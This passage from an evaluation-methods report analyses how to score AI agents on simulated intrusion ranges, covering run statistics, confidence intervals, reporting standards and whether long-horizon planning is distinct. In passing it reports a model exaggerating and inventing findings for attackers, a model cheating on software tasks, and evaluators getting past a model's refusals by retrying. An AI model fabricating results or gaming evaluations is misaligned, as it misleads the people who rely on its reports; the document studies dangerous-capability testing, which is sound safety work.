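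The campaign doesn't show that Claude could have run the operation alone. "A handful" of successes out of 30 also isn't comparable to a range's success rate, because the targets differed, the number of attempts on each isn't public, and Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts as it found them, which may have prevented further successes. No range in the table includes a model provider that can cut off the attacker. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to spend time checking its claims. On a range, an automatic grader rejects false claims.

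None of these cases compares models' range scores with their results on the same real systems. A direct test would run several models with different range scores, with permission, on the same set of company networks. Such a test is feasible. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a team of AI agents that searched a university network of 8,000 machines for weaknesses and outperformed nine of ten human participants. Repeating that exercise with models that AISI has already tested would show whether they rank in the same order on a live network as on the ranges, and would give measured human results for comparison.

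## What repeated runs do and do not show

Ranking models on a simulated or real network only makes sense if the gaps between their scores are larger than chance would produce. Most published range scores come from 5 to 16 runs per model, and chance can produce large gaps with so few runs.

Coding tasks are cheaper to run, so researchers have directly measured how much an agent's score on them depends on luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. Each combination attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points depending on which of its ten passes through the tasks was used.

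Runs still varied with the temperature set to 0, which should make a model repeat itself. Tiny rounding differences in the calculations were part of the cause. In one case, a model wrote the same 93 tokens in two runs, then searched a single file in one and a whole folder in the other. Only the run that searched the folder fixed the bug. Range runs are much longer, so they have more time to diverge. They also often use compaction, which the study left out and which could increase or reduce the variation.

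### Two formulas

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of success in every run of a range, and no run affects another. Then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The chance that all k runs fail is (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the chance that this doesn't happen.

GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged an 11 per cent success rate on Irregular's scenarios. An agent that succeeds in 11 per cent of its runs would pass OpenAI's rule of one success in 16 runs about 85 per cent of the time, because the chance that all 16 runs fail is 0.89^16, or about 15 per cent. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.11^3, or about one in 750.

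Evaluators have to estimate p from the runs they have. Four of the ten bakery runs succeeded. Putting 0.4 into the formulas gives a pass@3 of 78 per cent and a pass^3 of 6 per cent, whereas counting the possible sets of three runs gave 83 and 3 per cent. Bjarnason and colleagues use the counting method. For c successes in n runs, it is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

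Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Over many batches of ten runs, the counting method is right on average, while putting the observed success rate into the simple formulas makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high on average. Either method can be far off in a single batch.

Both simple formulas apply to a single range, not to an average over several. One coding agent in the study solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on average. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88 per cent of them at least once in five attempts and under 1 per cent in all five. It actually solved 52.9 per cent at least once and 15.5 per cent in all five, because its chance of success varied widely from task to task.

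The 11 per cent example assumes a single scenario. A model that always solved one of nine scenarios and never the others would also average 11 per cent, but it would pass OpenAI's rule only on that one.

Evaluators can avoid this confusion by publishing results for each scenario. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never. With the Carnegie Mellon support layer, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained an asset in all five runs on 28 of the 40 networks, in only some runs on 9 and in none on 3. These counts give a pass@5 of about 93 per cent and a pass^5 of 70 per cent, and show that much of its success was repeatable.

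### Margins of error on published counts

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true success rate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The usual textbook method works badly for small samples. For 1 success in 10 runs, it gives an interval from −9 to 29 per cent, although a success rate cannot be negative. For 12 successes in 12 runs, it gives a zero-width interval at 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that failure is impossible.

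*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals miss the true value too often when data are scarce, and recommended the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. Simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favoured Wilson, along with a Bayesian method called Jeffreys, for yes-or-no results. For an observed success rate p̂ in n runs, the Wilson interval is:

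[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The table applies it to AISI's ranges. The last column is one divided by the success rate, which is the number of attempts an attacker should expect to make per success. AISI usually limits runs on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens each. It tested the models on Zero Energy with safeguards off.

| Model and range | Successes | 95% interval | Attempts per success |
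|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% | 3.6 or more |
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2 to 40% | 2.5 to 56 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% | 1.7 to 9.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% | 1.2 to 3.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, The Last Ones | 7 of 10 | 40 to 89% | 1.1 to 2.5 |
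| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74 to 100% | 1 to 1.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76 to 100% | 1 to 1.3 |

Other methods give somewhat different limits. For Sonnet 4.5's two successes in five runs of the Equifax simulation, the more cautious Clopper-Pearson method gives about 5 to 85 per cent, and the Wilson method gives about 12 to 77 per cent.

Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, because an agent with a true success rate of 76 per cent would still succeed 12 times in a row about 4 per cent of the time. On its isolated tasks, AISI mainly reports the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. To show the same success rate on a range by the Wilson method, a model would need at least 16 successes and no failures, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are slightly too few.

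### Three successes against six

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the first (six of ten runs against three), but the two intervals overlap heavily. If the nine successes and eleven failures were divided at random into two groups of ten, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.37), so chance could easily explain the difference.

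That doesn't mean the checkpoints were equally good. If we assume beforehand that every success rate is equally likely for each checkpoint, the results give about a 90 per cent chance that the newer one is better. Only the newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower, which also suggests it is better. But if the first checkpoint also had ten runs there, the difference between its zero completions and the newer one's three has a p-value of 0.21, which is weak evidence too.

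AISI would need 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30 and 60 per cent. At $85 a run, the price of a long run with Opus, that would cost around $4,000 per checkpoint. A government institute can afford this, though running that many long attacks also takes time.

The gap on Zero Energy is much stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how many runs Sol had, which AISI's summary doesn't state. If Sol had just one run, equally capable models would produce the same split, with one failure for Sol and 12 successes for Astra, one time in 13. The chance falls to one in 91 with two failed runs, one in 455 with three, and less than one in a million with 12. Two or three failures are therefore enough to show that the models differ, but not how weak Sol is. Three failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as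 56 per cent, and 12 failures with one as high as 24 per cent.

A rule of thumb for how many times to run coding tests doesn't carry over to cyber ranges. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that about nine runs per agent can detect an improvement of two percentage points, but each of their runs covers 500 tasks, so much of the luck averages out, while a cyber-range run produces a single yes or no.

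Counting completed steps gives more information per run, but evaluators can't treat steps as separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) illustrates this mistake in a coding benchmark with two invented agents, each of which submits one program that passes 40 per cent of its tests. Counting each test as an attempt gives the agents pass@5 scores of 98 and 100 per cent, although each made only one attempt. In the bakery, an agent that completes four of eight milestones in one run has made one failed attempt, not eight attempts with four successes.

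The best run is a poor substitute for the average, too. In UK AISI's paper on its ranges, which covers models released up to February 2026, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. In April, the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. Someone who compared only those two numbers would see no progress. The best result also tends to rise as evaluators add runs, even if the model stays the same.

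### Why repeatability matters

A single success shows that the model can carry out the attack in that set-up. To estimate the cost of a successful attack, evaluators also need the success rate. If every run costs $85 and the first Mythos checkpoint's success rate is between 11 and 60 per cent, each success costs between about $140 and $790 on average. A difference that large could determine whether attacking a small company is worth the cost to a criminal.

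Consistency matters even more where someone might notice a failed attempt. Suppose a company detects each failed attempt with chance d and then shuts the attacker out for good. If the attacker can otherwise keep trying, the chance of ever succeeding is:

p / (p + d(1 − p))

If nobody is watching, d is 0 and any agent that can succeed will eventually do so. If the company catches half of all failed attempts, an agent that succeeds in 11 per cent of attempts eventually gets in about 20 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds in 90 per cent gets in about 95 per cent of the time. If the company catches every failure, each agent effectively has one attempt. The formula favours the attacker in one way, because it assumes that the defenders never interrupt a run that would have succeeded.

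Pass^k is the more useful score when several attempts all have to succeed, for example if an attacker wants to break into five branches of a company whose security teams share alerts.

Consistency alone is the wrong measure for judging the risk of an attack, because it doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On The Last Ones, the first Mythos checkpoint scores 0.16 and the newer one only 0.04, although the newer one finished more often. Opus 4.6, which failed all ten runs, scores 1. The measure does suit a customer who wants to know what to expect from a product.

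Rabanser and colleagues also tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The range results look more worrying, because the best model in April finished an undefended range in 3 of 10 runs, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was finishing a harder one every time. The two findings could both be true, because the reliability score used by Rabanser and colleagues also covers robustness to changed conditions and how well an agent predicts its own failures, and AISI measured neither.

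### When one success is enough

There is a good argument that a warning threshold shouldn't depend on repeatability. If missing a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a safe one, a developer should act before it has a precise success rate. OpenAI followed this reasoning when it rated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High and when it warned about the Critical level in August 2026, because it couldn't rule out either level.

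A success is also stronger evidence than a failure. One properly audited success proves that the true rate is above zero, whereas ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a rate of up to 28 per cent. Attackers can raise a low rate with a better scaffold or a larger budget, and they may not need to if they have many targets. An agent with an 11 per cent chance against each of 1,000 similar companies would get into about 110 of them with one attempt at each.

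The main weakness of a threshold based on one success is that whether a model passes depends on how many times the evaluator runs it. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of passing with 16 runs and a 63 per cent chance with 100. The threshold also doesn't distinguish a model that succeeds once from one that succeeds every time, although the second would call for much stronger protections.

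A single audited success should be enough to trigger precautions, as long as the evaluator fixes the number of runs beforehand. Low repeatability is a poor reason to withhold them, partly because 10 or 16 runs can't establish that a success rate is safely low. OpenAI relied on the model's inconsistent results when it kept GPT-5.2-Codex below its High capability threshold in December 2025. That was defensible under OpenAI's definition of High, which requires a model to work at scale, but the evidence came from three runs of each task. Evaluators also need the success rate to compare models, estimate costs or judge the danger to a monitored network.

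### Twelve runs of one network

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes show that it can repeat an attack on Zero Energy. They are much weaker evidence that it could attack another company's network, because all 12 runs used the same network.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these two kinds of uncertainty. If evaluators test an agent on M networks drawn at random from a larger population, with N runs on each, the variance of its average score is:

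(τ² + σ²/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the agent's true success rate varies between networks, and σ² is the average variance of a single run on one network. Adding runs shrinks only the second term. With one network, M is 1, so the first term equals τ² however many runs the evaluators add.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent succeeds half the time on average, but its true success rate varies between networks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

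| Test | Typical error in the average |
|---|---|
| 12 runs on one network | 32 points |
| 120 runs on one network | 30 points |
| 1 run on each of 12 networks | 14 points |

Running an agent ten times as often on the same network barely reduces the error. Running it once on each of twelve networks cuts the error by more than half, but can't show whether the agent would succeed repeatedly on any one of them.

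In the *Synthetic APTs* experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 beat AI defenders in all ten runs on one network and in none of ten on the other. Each result looks highly repeatable, but results can differ greatly between networks. The combined success rate of 50 per cent therefore does not reflect performance on either network.

For its isolated tasks, AISI calculates error bands by resampling both the tasks and the runs 1,000 times, so the bands reflect uncertainty from the choice of tasks as well as from luck in each attempt. It can't do this for Zero Energy, because there is only one network to sample.

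Building a dozen ranges as elaborate as Zero Energy would take years at AISI's pace of five months each. A quicker but partial test would be to vary one range. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of fields or the names of tools, and comparing success before and after. AISI could rename the machines in Zero Energy, rearrange its layout or swap one security product for another. If the success rate fell sharply, the original 12 successes would have depended on details of that network. If it stayed at 100 per cent, the result would be more general, though the variants would still share many design choices.

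Algorithmically generated networks, like most of the forty from Carnegie Mellon, make it easier to increase M. But Milletarì and Kundu warn that extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. Forty layouts with similar known weaknesses may represent little more than one kind of company.

### Dropped runs and changed models

Excluding a run can change both a score and its margin of error. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 finished runs give an interval of 74 to 100 per cent for its success rate. Counting the interrupted twelfth run as a failure changes the interval to 65 to 99 per cent. The difference could be much larger if several runs were missing.

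A fault can bias the results even if it is unrelated to the agent's actions. If faults occur at random times, they are more likely to interrupt a run that lasts 60 hours than one that lasts 20. Dropping interrupted runs then makes a model look faster than it is. It may also make the model look more successful, if long runs fail more often. Repeating an interrupted run doesn't fully fix this, because the replacement may be short.

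Refusals and cheating raise a similar problem, because they depend on the model. METR (2026) estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. Two careful evaluators could therefore publish different results from the same tests. Evaluators should choose their exclusion rules before they see the outcomes.

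Pooling runs from different checkpoints is a different kind of mistake, because the result is an average across models rather than the success rate of any one of them. Combining the runs of the two Mythos checkpoints gives 9 successes in 20 runs and a narrower interval, but that interval is for the average of the two. The same problem arises if a developer updates the model, or the evaluators change the scaffold, halfway through a set of ten runs.

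### When one run affects another

Both formulas and the Wilson interval assume that runs are independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k often differs from p^k because this assumption fails.

Suppose a faulty connection makes the bakery's kitchen unreachable on seven days in ten, and the agent always succeeds on the other three. An evaluator who does three runs on one day will see either three successes or three failures, so pass@3 and pass^3 are both 30 per cent. With the same average success rate, the formulas would give 66 and 3 per cent respectively. Spreading the runs over several days would reveal the problem.

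Agents can also help one another, as they did in AISI's July tests. If ten successes in ten runs all depend on one agent's notes, the evidence is closer to one success in one run. The lower bound of the Wilson interval is 21 per cent for one success in one run, compared with 72 per cent for ten in ten.

The effect on margins of error can be large. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, many trials shared the same prompt and game history, and accounting for this made the intervals about four times as wide in the median case. Nobody has published a similar correction for a cyber range. Evaluators could at least check whether success rates differ between dates or servers.

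### What a range report should state

Existing reports already contain many of these items, but rarely all of them.

- **The agent and its conditions.** This means the exact checkpoint, scaffold, token and time limits, safeguard setting and internet access.
- **Every run.** The report should give the number that started, finished, succeeded and failed, including for models that never succeeded. Each excluded run needs a reason.
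- **Results for each range or scenario.** OpenAI could replace "pass" with the number of successes out of 16. Readers could then compare two models scenario by scenario with a paired test, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* does, instead of comparing two overall percentages.
- **The average success rate, with an interval and the method used to calculate it.** Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k and pass^k beside it, and the value of k has to be clear.
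- **The time, tokens and cost of all runs.** A median for successful runs alone leaves out what an attacker would spend on failures.
- **How runs failed.** *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) asks testers to record recurring failures, how serious each error was, whether the agent recovered and how complete the log of each run is. On a range, the stage at which each run stopped would be especially useful.
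- **What evaluators decided in advance.** This includes the number of runs, the pass mark and the treatment of refusals, faults and cheating.
- **How many different networks the result covers, and whether anything could have passed from one run to the next.**

Evaluators can do all of this without revealing how an attack worked. For the comparison on Zero Energy, the most useful addition to AISI's summary would be the number of Sol's failed runs.

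## Is long-horizon planning a separate capability?

Evaluators often say that ranges measure long-horizon planning as well as hacking skill. Repeated runs alone can't test this, because a low score can have several causes. An agent that finishes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs may plan badly, lack a skill that the range requires, or make small errors that add up over 32 steps.

If long-horizon planning is a separate capability, two agents could be equally good at every isolated task and still perform differently on a range because only one keeps a coherent plan. In the bakery example, both agents could take over any single machine, but only one would keep track of which office computer connects to the kitchen.

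Whether long-horizon planning is a separate capability affects how much warning governments and developers get of a dangerous model. If it is separate, it could improve sharply while scores on isolated tasks stay the same, and only range evaluations would reveal the improvement. If range results follow from the success rate on each step, evaluators could largely predict them from cheaper tests.

### Good at tasks, worse on ranges

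Models that reliably solve long isolated tasks can still fail to finish a full range. AISI's six longest isolated tasks would each take a human expert at least eight hours. In May 2026, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed that cap. On The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 runs. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks every time under the cap, but its newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In Irregular's two suites, GPT-6 Astra similarly succeeded in every run on two of the three groups of isolated tasks, but in 59 per cent of its scenario runs.

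These results show that ranges are harder than isolated tasks, which is a weaker claim than the one about planning. A 20-hour range should be harder than an eight-hour task for almost any agent. The long isolated tasks also require some planning, because spending eight hours taking a program apart involves keeping track of what has been tried. AISI also says its isolated tasks cover only some of the abilities that matter in real attacks. An agent could solve all of them and still be weak at moving between machines.

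Models that score alike on isolated tasks but differently on ranges are better evidence of a separate capability. AISI ran the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro five times on each of 70 isolated tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5. But on the range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro scored below even Claude Sonnet 4.5.

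The low token cap on the isolated tasks probably doesn't explain this, because the same models still matched when AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. AISI also found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges, so the cause is not just one awkward step in The Last Ones. V4-Pro occasionally refused an isolated task, but AISI got past these refusals by retrying.

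The matches are rough, though. Only 8 of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so they could miss a real difference in the hardest skills. AISI's lightly tuned set-up may also matter, because a scaffold that suits a model badly probably hurts its performance more over a long run than a short one.

### How small errors add up

A low completion rate doesn't require a separate planning ability. Suppose an agent gets past each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones with the same probability s, whatever happened earlier, and one failure ends the run. Then:

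chance of finishing = s^32

An agent with a 96.3 per cent chance of completing each step finishes 30 per cent of its runs. At 98.4 per cent per step, it finishes 60 per cent. The results for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos checkpoint could therefore come from failure rates of 3.7 and 1.6 per cent per step. Evaluators who tested single steps would need about 900 attempts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

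The same arithmetic could explain much of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's scenarios. Irregular reports that Sol succeeded in 94 and 85 per cent of its runs on the two groups of isolated tasks where Astra never failed. If a scenario required three or four tasks from each group, Sol would succeed 41 to 51 per cent as often as Astra, and it actually succeeded 46 per cent as often. Because Astra never failed those tasks, its failures in about four in ten scenario runs must come from evasion, where it is still weak, or from something that the isolated tasks don't measure.

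The formula can also be checked against how far agents get. If every step is equally hard, the average number of steps completed is s + s² + … + s³². So s can be calculated from an observed average, then used to predict how many runs should finish. The table shows this calculation for four models that AISI ran ten times each on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Average steps | Runs that should finish | Runs that did |
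|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0.8 | 0 |

All four finished less often than the formula predicts, with 4 completions in total instead of about 10. Some of this could be luck, but runs seem to fail late more often than they would if every step were equally hard. The later steps may require more skill. The agents may also lose track of their plans as the record of the run grows, which would support the claim about planning. Or some runs may have been making progress when they ran out of tokens.

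### Ord's half-life

Builders decide how finely to divide an attack, so a step is an arbitrary unit. The Oxford researcher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. He took METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and proposed that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it completes tasks of length T half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is:

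success rate = 2^(−t/T)

Under Ord's formula, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. The formula also predicts that the task length an agent can complete 80 per cent of the time is about a third of the length it can complete half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80 per cent and 59 minutes at 50 per cent, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

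Ord inferred that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. The formula has no separate term for planning. If agents lost track of their plans as they worked, their failure rate should rise over a long task, but Ord didn't think the data justified assuming any such change.

He cautioned that he had not run a formal statistical comparison and did not know whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of task. The formula also fitted human results badly. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which by the formula implies a success rate of 6 per cent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was more than 20 per cent.

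In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution, which adds a second number, k:

success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life formula. The failure rate falls as a task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows the success rates these values imply.

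| Task length | Half-life formula (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of T | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| four times T | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| eight times T | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life formula predicts, and humans do better still. People may be better at fixing earlier mistakes, which is part of what evaluators mean by long-horizon planning. But Ord pointed out in 2025 that a group of people with different abilities would produce a similar success curve even if none of them fixed their mistakes, because the strongest people account for most of the successes on the longest tasks.

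Hamilton also found that k has hardly changed as AI models improved, meaning that their failure rates fell by similar proportions throughout a task. This counts against the idea that newer models have gained a distinct planning ability, which should help most on long tasks and so lower k. The evidence is limited, because k is hard to estimate for any one model and another curve, the log-logistic, fits METR's data slightly better. METR's tasks also aren't intrusions. Its data compare separate tasks of different lengths, so a falling failure rate there is compatible with the late failures on The Last Ones.

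The assumption that one mistake ends an attempt now looks too strict. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with five attempts per task in each condition. Letting a model submit another answer after a wrong one improved results on all five benchmarks. Splitting the budget among several shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the agent's earlier work stays in place, as it does on a cyber range. Agents can evidently make good use of a long attempt after an early failure, at least outside cybersecurity.

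### AISI's time horizons

AISI also measures time horizons in human working time. It fits a curve to a model's success rate, which falls as isolated tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 80 per cent. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been eight months. Leaving out any one model would have put the February figure between 4.1 and 5 months, and METR's software tasks give a similar figure of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

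AISI bases its horizons on isolated tasks because it had too few ranges to fit a trend. A model's horizon on these tasks can grow because the model gets better at long puzzles involving a single program, so the trend in horizons doesn't show that planning across a network has improved at the same pace.

Saturation also limits the method. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80 per cent, evaluators need tasks that the model fails. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few experts on those six. Once models solved nearly all of them, evaluators could no longer tell from the data how quickly success would fall on longer tasks. The horizon remains measurable under the 2.5-million-token cap only because the cap makes models fail more often.

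In a later post, from the summer of 2026, AISI found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the strongest models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend among models released over the previous year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the higher cap, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

The 14-hour figure allows a rough test of the planning claim. An agent that completes 14-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time should complete a 20-hour task about 73 per cent of the time by Ord's original formula, or 76 per cent if k is 0.6. The newer Mythos checkpoint's 6 completions of The Last Ones in 10 runs would be unremarkable at either rate. GPT-5.5's 3 in 10 would be surprising, because an agent with a 73 per cent success rate would complete 3 or fewer of 10 runs less than 1 per cent of the time.

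Something the isolated tasks don't capture therefore seems to have held GPT-5.5 back on the range, though it may not be planning. The calculation is also uncertain. The 14-hour figure is longer than any task AISI used and comes from a trend across several models, so GPT-5.5's own horizon may be shorter. The 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is also an estimate.

### One general ability?

Both kinds of test may mostly measure a model's overall capability, as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored close to each other on both. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level isolated tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 in the results published at the time, and both averaged about 22 steps. AISI's first post on Mythos Preview gives it 73 per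 cent on expert-level tasks, which would put it narrowly ahead on both tests.

AISI sees the rise in cyber ability as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and programming. The AI research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. It reports that some sceptics have argued that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic suggested, because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks.

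Weaker models fit the pattern too. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws, and averaged 11 steps on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and averaged 17 steps. The leading American models were well ahead of both on each test. NIST combines each model's results on many cyber tasks into a single score, using a method based on item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. On NIST's scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Because this method gives each model only one number, it can't show whether that number combines several abilities.

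Planning and hacking scores could also rise together even if the abilities were separate, because developers may improve both in the same training run. Exceptions to the pattern are therefore more informative. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but fell far behind it on the range, which is hard to explain with a single ability. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite, so progress is less uniform than the averages suggest.

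Another exception is hard to explain under either view. GPT-5.5 and Sol scored almost the same on Irregular's scenarios, but Sol finished The Last Ones far more often. Both tests are supposed to measure long-horizon planning, so a single planning ability would not predict this difference any better than a single general ability would.

Evaluators could look for a planning ability by predicting each model's range results from its isolated-task scores. If the models that score higher than predicted on one range also do so on others, the ranges probably measure something that isolated tasks don't. This would take more ranges, and more models tested on all of them, than anyone has published so far.

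### Experiments that could settle it

More detailed records of failed runs would help show whether long-horizon planning is a separate capability. Runs that keep stopping at the same step suggest a missing skill. If the agent loses its plan instead, failures should become more common as the run goes on, even at steps it handles well when it reaches them sooner. AISI's chart doesn't show where each failed run ended.

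Even a full list would leave some doubt, because the hard steps may also come late. Evaluators could separate difficulty from run length by starting some runs partway through. AISI could save the state of The Last Ones after step 11, where GLM-5.2 stalled, and give fresh copies of the model accurate notes on everything found so far. If the fresh copies usually got past step 12, that step was not too hard, and the original runs probably failed because of their long records or an earlier bad decision. If the fresh copies stalled too, GLM-5.2 probably lacks a skill that step 12 requires.

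Some apparent planning failures may be memory failures. McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold condensed the agent's record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. If the condensed record omits a password the agent needs later, the resulting failure may look like poor planning. Short tasks rarely reach that limit, so this weakness would lower range scores much more than isolated-task scores. Evaluators could check by giving the agent a searchable copy of its full record and seeing whether it finishes more often.

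Evaluators could measure recovery by causing the same setback in every run. In the bakery, they could change the manager's password just after the agent uses it, then count how many agents find another way into the kitchen. If two models were equally good at isolated tasks but one recovered much more often, that would strongly support at least one part of the planning claim. The Astra models' experiments on Zero Energy suggest that the models recover well when a standard method fails.

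The most direct test is to give the agent a plan. OpenAI did a version of this when it gave hints to o3 and o4-mini, which got further into the retailer's network but still didn't reach the objective. Carnegie Mellon did roughly the reverse by letting the models make the decisions and having a support layer carry them out, which helped far more. Both results suggest that a lack of technical skill held those older models back, although the support layer probably made planning easier too.

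A fuller experiment would test the same model with a supplied plan, with technical help in carrying out the intrusion, with both, and with neither. If the plan alone raised the completion rate from 30 to 90 per cent, poor planning would be the likely cause of most failures. If the plan made little difference but the technical help did, planning would not be the main problem. If each kind of help removed some failures, the experiment would show how much each contributes on that range.

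Giving an agent a plan also reveals which machines matter and saves tokens it would have spent searching, so the agent might finish more often without being any better at keeping to a plan. To separate these effects, evaluators could give every agent the plan at the start but repeat it throughout the run for only half of them. Any improvement from the reminders would show that agents lose track of plans they already have.

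Zero Energy has no planted route, but the successful Astra runs have found at least one. AISI could give that route to Sol, which never solved the range. If Sol then succeeded, that would suggest it has the skills to carry out the attack and originally failed because it didn't find the route or didn't keep to it.
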